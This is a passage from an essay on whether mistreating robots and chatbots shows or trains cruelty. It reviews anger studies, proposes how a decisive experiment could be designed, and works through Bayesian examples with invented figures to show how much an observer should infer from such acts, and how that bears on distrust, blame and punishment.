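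Wider evidence supports this. In 2024 Sophie Kjærvik and Bushman combined 154 studies of ways to manage anger, with 10,189 participants in total. Activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations on average. Activities that excite the body, such as hitting a bag or jogging, had almost no average effect (a reduction of 0.02). So beating a robot would probably do little, on average, to raise or lower an angry person's anger or aggression.

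In 2018 Lindie Liang and colleagues asked 195 workers to remember a time when their boss had abused them, then let some of them attack an on-screen voodoo doll of the boss with pins, pliers and fire. Those who did felt less unjustly treated afterwards. This seems to support venting, but the researchers didn't test how anyone went on to treat the boss, so the result doesn't show that venting improves behaviour.

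Look-alikes might also protect people by keeping dangerous people occupied. Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna found in 2009 that violent crime in America fell slightly on evenings when many people were watching violent films. They suggest that the young men most likely to get into fights were sitting in the cinema instead of drinking. Similarly, a violent man who spends Saturday night smashing a robot at home can't spend it fighting outside a bar. This would be a real benefit, but any other activity that kept him occupied would provide it equally well.

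### What a decisive study would need

A good test of the training claim would have to randomly assign people to mistreat a look-alike or not. Otherwise, any difference between the groups could be due to who chooses to mistreat look-alikes. *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar experiment on kindness, in which people were randomly assigned to groups where an AI agent did or didn't ask for their help, and their well-being was then measured. Researchers could do the same with insults, then measure how participants treat other people.

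The two groups should also do the same physical thing. If one group kicks a robot dog that whimpers and the other kicks the same robot with the sound off, a difference between them can't come from exercise, boredom or getting used to breaking things. Both groups should know that the robot feels nothing, since that separates this question from the one about animals.

The practice would have to last for months, because Kant and Locke were talking about habits. If the effect is as small as the one Prescott and colleagues found for games, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Assessors who don't know which group each participant was in would then have to measure how participants treat beings that can suffer. They might ask participants' partners, or watch how patiently participants handle a nervous dog.

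Random assignment has its own problem, because most people told to kick a robot won't enjoy it, and onlookers worry about those who do. A study could instead recruit people who already own robots they like to hit, and switch off the whimpering for a randomly chosen half. This would be even easier with chatbots. A company could randomly vary whether its chatbot pleads, answers flatly or ends the conversation when a user becomes abusive. With the users' consent, it could then ask the people they live with how the users behave at home.

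Children are the group Locke worried about, but they are also the hardest to study. Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers train five-year-olds to torment a robot for a year to see whether it makes them cruel. Researchers could instead find children who already kick a robot, teach a random half of them to treat it gently, and see whether those children become gentler with the class hamster than the others.

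## How far an observer should change their opinion

Nobody has run a decisive test of the training claim, but people still have to decide how to treat someone they have seen mistreat a look-alike. Suppose a woman is going on holiday and her neighbour, who torments a robot dog for fun, offers to look after her real one. She wants to know how likely he is to be cruel already, which is a question about the evidence claim. Whether his hobby will make him crueller over the years hardly matters to her.

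### An invented example

Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an opinion. It is easiest to use with odds. If 2% of people are cruel, the odds that a randomly chosen person is cruel are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The observer multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the behaviour is from people with the trait than from people without it:

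Odds after seeing the behaviour = odds before × likelihood ratio

The figures here are invented. Suppose 2% of people are markedly cruel, and half of them would torment a robot for fun if they had the chance, as would 5% of other people. The likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 5%, or 10. Seeing the neighbour torment a robot for fun therefore raises the odds that the neighbour is markedly cruel from 1:49 to 10:49, a probability of about 17%.

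Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 people, 20 are cruel, and 10 of those would torment the robot. Of the other 980, 49 would also torment it. So 10 of the 59 people who would torment it are cruel.

The neighbour is now more than eight times as likely to be cruel as a randomly chosen person, but he probably isn't cruel, because only about a sixth of people who torment robots are. An observer can easily miss this by confusing that figure with the share of cruel people who would torment a robot, which is half.

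The result depends heavily on how many other people would do the same thing.

| Share of other people who would torment the robot | Likelihood ratio | Chance he is cruel if he does it | Chance he is cruel if he declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 17% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 2 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 1 | 2% | 2% |

It also depends on what the observer thought beforehand. If she already put the chance that he was cruel at 20%, perhaps because she had heard him threaten a cat, a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise it to 71%.

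### What it shows when someone declines

If tormenting the robot counts against a person, declining must count in their favour. In the first row of the table, 10 cruel people and 931 others decline, so the chance that someone who declines is cruel falls from 2% to about 1.1%. The two groups together make up the original 1,000 people, of whom 2% are cruel, so if the chance is above 2% among those who torment the robot, it must be below 2% among those who don't.

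Seeing someone mistreat a robot dog should raise an observer's suspicion that the person is cruel. Seeing someone decline to do so should lower it, but by much less, because nearly everyone declines. The suspicion should fall only if the person had the chance, so someone who has never come across a robot dog gets no credit for leaving it alone.

Sparrow denies that kindness to a robot is real kindness, but he can accept the arithmetic because he grants that such kindness is some evidence of a kind disposition. Patting a robot dog would be no evidence of this only if cruel people were just as likely as others to do it. That is possible, since a cruel person might pat one to look gentle, but it seems unlikely.

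*Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether observers condemn cruelty to robots more than they praise kindness. Each of 146 American adults read four short stories about people's treatment of robots, all set at one of ten levels from very bad to very good, and rated each person's virtue from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged about 3.1 at the worst level and 7.9 at the best, which are equally far from the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues concluded that participants praised kind behaviour as much as they condemned cruel behaviour.

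One weakness of the experiment is that its questionnaire asked about prudence, justice, courage and temperance, not kindness. Another is that the main analysis relied on three questions about whether the act was permissible, and people's answers to the three barely agreed with each other (a reliability of 0.29, when researchers usually want at least 0.7). The participants may also have given too much credit for kindness to robots. Their ratings can't show whether people who are kind to robots are kinder to anyone else.

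### What a correlation means for one person

Psychologists usually report correlations and rarely report likelihood ratios. Many of the correlations between traits such as aggression and harmless cruelty, or feelings about it, are around 0.2 or 0.3. Working out what such a figure implies about one person takes some calculation.

Suppose the correlation between tormenting look-alikes and having a cruel disposition is 0.2, and that both follow a bell curve. The 10% of people who torment look-alikes most are, on average, 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on that behaviour. Multiplying that by 0.2 gives their average cruelty, about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. A person with that score would be crueller than about 64% of people, compared with 50% for an average person.

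Under the same assumptions, someone in this group has about a 4% chance of being among the cruellest 2% of people, so the likelihood ratio is only about 2. Even with a correlation of 0.5, which is large for personality research, the chance would be about 9% and the likelihood ratio about 5. The ratio of 10 in the invented example may therefore be too high for most harmless acts that resemble cruelty.

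Assuming a bell curve could be misleading, however. If most people never torment anything and a handful do it constantly, a low correlation across the whole population could hide a strong link in that handful. Researchers would have to study the extreme cases directly to find out.

### What raises or lowers the ratio

Anything that makes the act more common among people who aren't cruel lowers the likelihood ratio. If a fifth of them would do it, the ratio can't be more than 5, even if every cruel person would do it. Roughly one in five of the children who came near the robot in the Osaka mall may have physically abused it. If the rate was the same among the children who weren't cruel, an onlooker who started out thinking there was a 2% chance that a particular child was cruel should have raised that to no more than about 9% after seeing the child abuse the robot.

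An observer should consider the person's age and company. Curiosity and laughing friends may explain much of what the children in the mall did, but they explain less when an adult torments a robot with nobody watching.

The person's belief about whether the thing feels pain can matter even more. Few decent people would keep hurting something they thought could feel pain, so tormenting a robot while believing it suffers is strong evidence of cruelty. Many more decent people might do the same to a robot they were sure felt nothing, so the act would then be weaker evidence.

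Observers have to guess at motives, but a person's manner can help. *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, 2012) describes research in which people gave a child less credit for mowing a neighbour's lawn if he did it grudgingly after his mother suggested it. In another study, people thought better of an employee who smiled when agreeing to help a colleague than of one who grimaced. Similarly, a person who grimaces while hitting a robot is probably not doing it for pleasure.

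Repeated incidents are harder to assess because they are rarely independent. If five incidents were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio would be 32, enough to raise a 2% chance to about 40%. But when a man kicks a robot ten times in one evening, all ten kicks may have a single cause, such as drink or a bad day at work, so the tenth adds very little evidence to the first nine. Ten kicks on different days, in different moods and with different people around, are much better evidence.

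### When the act adds nothing

An act like this is mostly evidence of a motive, so an observer who already knows the motive may learn nothing more from the act. In another invented example, 20 people in every 1,000 are cruel, and 15 of them like hearing a robot dog whimper as if in pain, as do 30 of the other 980. If the woman learns only that her neighbour is one of these 45 people, the chance that he is cruel is 15 in 45, or a third.

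Now suppose that, among the people who like the sound, one in three of the cruel ones and one in three of the others have tormented a robot to hear it. That makes 5 cruel people and 10 others. If she then learns that her neighbour has tormented a robot, the chance that he is cruel is 5 in 15, which is still a third.

People seem to reason in a similar way. Critcher and colleagues told 119 people about two men, Justin and Nate, who had each found a wallet full of cash. Justin decided quickly what to do, while Nate thought about it for a long time. Participants judged Justin's character to be worse than Nate's when both men kept the money, and better when both handed it in, because they took his speed as a sign that he was certain. Once the researchers accounted for how certain each man seemed, speed made no further difference. A second experiment, with 553 students, suggested that certainty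 mattered largely because of the motives it implied.

Acting without hesitation is more ambiguous when a man hits a robot than when he takes the money from a wallet he has found. If he pockets the money at once, he seems untroubled by stealing, because everyone knows that it belongs to somebody. If he hits a robot at once, he may only be certain that it can't feel anything.

Even when an observer already knows that someone enjoys the whimpering, the act can be further evidence of cruelty if cruel people are more likely than others to act on that enjoyment. A man who likes the whimpering but is ashamed of liking it may leave the robot alone, so a man who goes ahead may have less shame or less self-control. Observers seldom know the motive in advance, though, and usually have to infer it from the act, as Hume pointed out.

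### Giving bad behaviour too much weight

People tend to give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour when they judge someone's character. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* (2017) summarises an explanation that the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer offered in 1979. Observers take one dishonest act as a sign of a dishonest person, but they learn little from one honest act, because dishonest people often behave honestly too. One unkind act, however, does not convince them that a person is unkind, since the person may have been provoked or in a bad mood.

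In the late 1980s John Skowronski and Donal Carlston argued more generally that people give bad acts more weight than good ones because they find them more informative. This is sometimes justified. In the first invented example, tormenting the robot moved the probability by 15 percentage points and declining to do so moved it by only one. But it is a mistake to give the same weight to bad behaviour that is common among decent people.

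Observers may be less prone to this mistake when the behaviour is only mildly bad. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment by Bogdan Wojciszke and colleagues. Extremely bad behaviour, such as causing an accident and driving off, outweighed extremely good behaviour, but moderately bad behaviour, such as pushing to the front of a queue, did not outweigh moderately good behaviour. In the 2017 paper's own studies, people thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly. People who expect occasional lapses from a decent person have no reason to decide that someone is bad because of one lapse. Observers may therefore judge a kick at a robot sensibly if they class it with queue-jumping, but they will probably make too much of it if they class it with torturing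 a dog.

People also hold bad opinions of others less firmly than good ones. In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018), participants predicted the choices of two strangers who could earn money by giving someone painful electric shocks. One would give a shock for about £0.43 and the other for about £2.40. The researchers designed the choices so that a computer following Bayes's rule exactly would learn equally well about both strangers. But participants were less certain about the worse stranger and changed their opinion of that stranger more readily.

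In *Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive*, a comment on this research, Todorov (2018) notes that people often judge someone to be bad after one immoral act but leave themselves room to correct that judgment. An observer who then avoids the person has little chance to correct it. If the woman stops speaking to her neighbour, she may never find out that he is gentle with real dogs. Siegel and colleagues warn that people who wrongly decide that someone is bad may end a valuable relationship too early.

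### Doubts about stable traits

All of these calculations assume that people have lasting traits such as cruelty, which some philosophers doubt. Situationists hold that people's circumstances explain most of what they do, and that observers make too much of character. Harman (2009) writes in *Skepticism about Character Traits* that social psychologists have shown that people tend to judge each other's traits inaccurately because they ignore the situation.

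*The Indispensability of Character* (2001) points out that Harman's main evidence was Milgram's obedience experiments. Most participants obeyed, and they can't all have been unusually cruel. Harman also cites a 1973 experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson sent trainee priests past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry.

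The philosopher John Doris accepts that people differ, but he thinks their lasting traits are mostly narrow. A person might be reliably honest in exams without being honest about money. If Doris is right, the woman can expect her neighbour to torment robots again, but she can infer much less about how he would treat a dog.

Gopal Sreenivasan replies in *Errors about errors* (2002) that the experiments were poor tests of whether anyone has a character trait, though he accepts the data. Michael DePaul argues that Plato would have predicted these results, since he thought real virtue was too rare for most people to do the right thing under pressure. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, doubts that the errors people make in laboratories are widespread in everyday life.

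In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal. A child's behavior in one kind of test was only weakly related to their behavior in another, with an average correlation of a little over 0.2. Situationists often cite this finding. But if any two acts correlate at 0.2, a person's total over ten situations should correlate at about 0.71 with their total over another ten. A long and varied record can therefore be a good guide to someone's character even when a single act is a poor one.

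Situationism is best taken as a reason to treat any single act as weak evidence of character, especially when the act has an obvious outside cause. The same goes for good behaviour. If a man is gentle with his robot only when his mother is visiting, his gentleness shows very little about him.

### Judging from a video clip

Clarke's doubt about laboratory findings is reasonable when people judge neighbours they have known for years. It is less reassuring when people judge strangers online because, much like participants in an experiment, they have one act to go on and very little context.

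In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris had people read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when readers knew that the writers had been assigned a side, they tended to think that those who had defended Castro liked him more. Viewers of the Boston Dynamics video may have made the same mistake if they thought less of the man for kicking the robot. He was doing his job, so the kicks are hardly evidence about his character.

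Selection can also weaken the evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a decent robot owner does something that looks cruel on one day in 100 and a cruel owner does so on one day in 10. If an observer watches a randomly chosen day and sees such an act, the likelihood ratio is 10. But suppose someone films both owners for a year and posts only the worst moment of each. If the days are independent, the decent owner's clip has a 97% chance of looking cruel, and the cruel owner's is practically certain to. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.03, so a cruel-looking clip is almost worthless as evidence.

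People who post clips choose what to post, and shocking clips spread further than dull ones. A viewer should therefore consider how much footage a clip was chosen from. Security footage that happens to show a stranger beating a robot is better evidence than the most shocking ten seconds that someone's enemy could find.

### Trusting someone less and punishing him

The woman can reasonably ask someone else to look after her dog even if there is only a 4% chance that her neighbour is cruel. If another sitter is just as good and she has no reason to distrust him, she loses nothing by choosing him, and her neighbour loses only a few days with a dog.

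People base such choices on trivial acts. In another experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues, participants choosing a chief executive preferred a more expensive candidate to one who had asked for a frivolous perk such as a marble table, because they took the request as a sign of poor integrity. In a game that Siegel and colleagues ran, 163 people entrusted about half as much money to the worse stranger as to the better one.

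Punishment needs much stronger evidence because it does serious harm if the observer is wrong. In the first invented example, 49 of the 59 people who would torment the robot are not cruel, so an observer who punished all 59 for cruelty would be wrong about most of them. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as a rule about odds, this means punishing someone only if the odds of guilt are better than 10 to 1. An observer who starts from odds of 1 to 49 would need a likelihood ratio of more than 490 to reach that threshold.

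Even overwhelming evidence of a cruel character would not by itself justify punishment. Courts punish people for what they have done, and having a cruel character is not a crime. American courts generally don't even let prosecutors use a defendant's bad character to prove that he committed a particular offence. If the neighbour owns the robot and nobody suffers, punishing him would mean punishing him for something he might do later.

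Blame requires more confidence than distrust but less than punishment. On Scanlon's account, to blame someone is to respond to what their act means given their reasons, so the observer has to be fairly confident about those reasons. It would be strange to reproach the neighbour for having a one in six chance of being cruel. If he says that he loves the whimpering because it sounds like a dog in agony, the observer can blame him for that without making any prediction about him.

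People don't always separate judging someone cruel from wanting him to suffer. *The Relationship Between Judgments of Evil and Punishment Judgments* describes research by Russell Webster and colleagues in which those who believed more strongly that some people are purely evil were more in favour of the death penalty and recommended longer prison sentences. This is only a correlation, but it fits the worry that someone who decides a man is thoroughly cruel will want to see him suffer for it.

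Distrust can also amount to punishment when enough people act on it. Bauman and Helzer, in *Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others*, note that people tend to avoid those who break moral rules. A man seen in a clip barely notices if one viewer decides not to hire him, but if every employer in his town does the same, he loses his livelihood, perhaps on evidence that would justify only a slight preference for another candidate.

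What people say to someone who does such a thing may also matter. The philosopher Mark Alfano argues that calling people generous or hard-working can make them more so. It is less certain that bad labels work the same way, but if they do, calling a teenager a sadist for kicking a robot could do more harm than the kick.

The woman with the dog could learn more than any of these figures can tell her by inviting her neighbour over before her holiday and watching how he behaves with the dog. He may be on his best behaviour, so one pleasant afternoon wouldn't prove much. But if he stays patient over several visits, even when the dog chews his shoes, she will have better evidence of how he treats dogs than watching him with a robot could give her.
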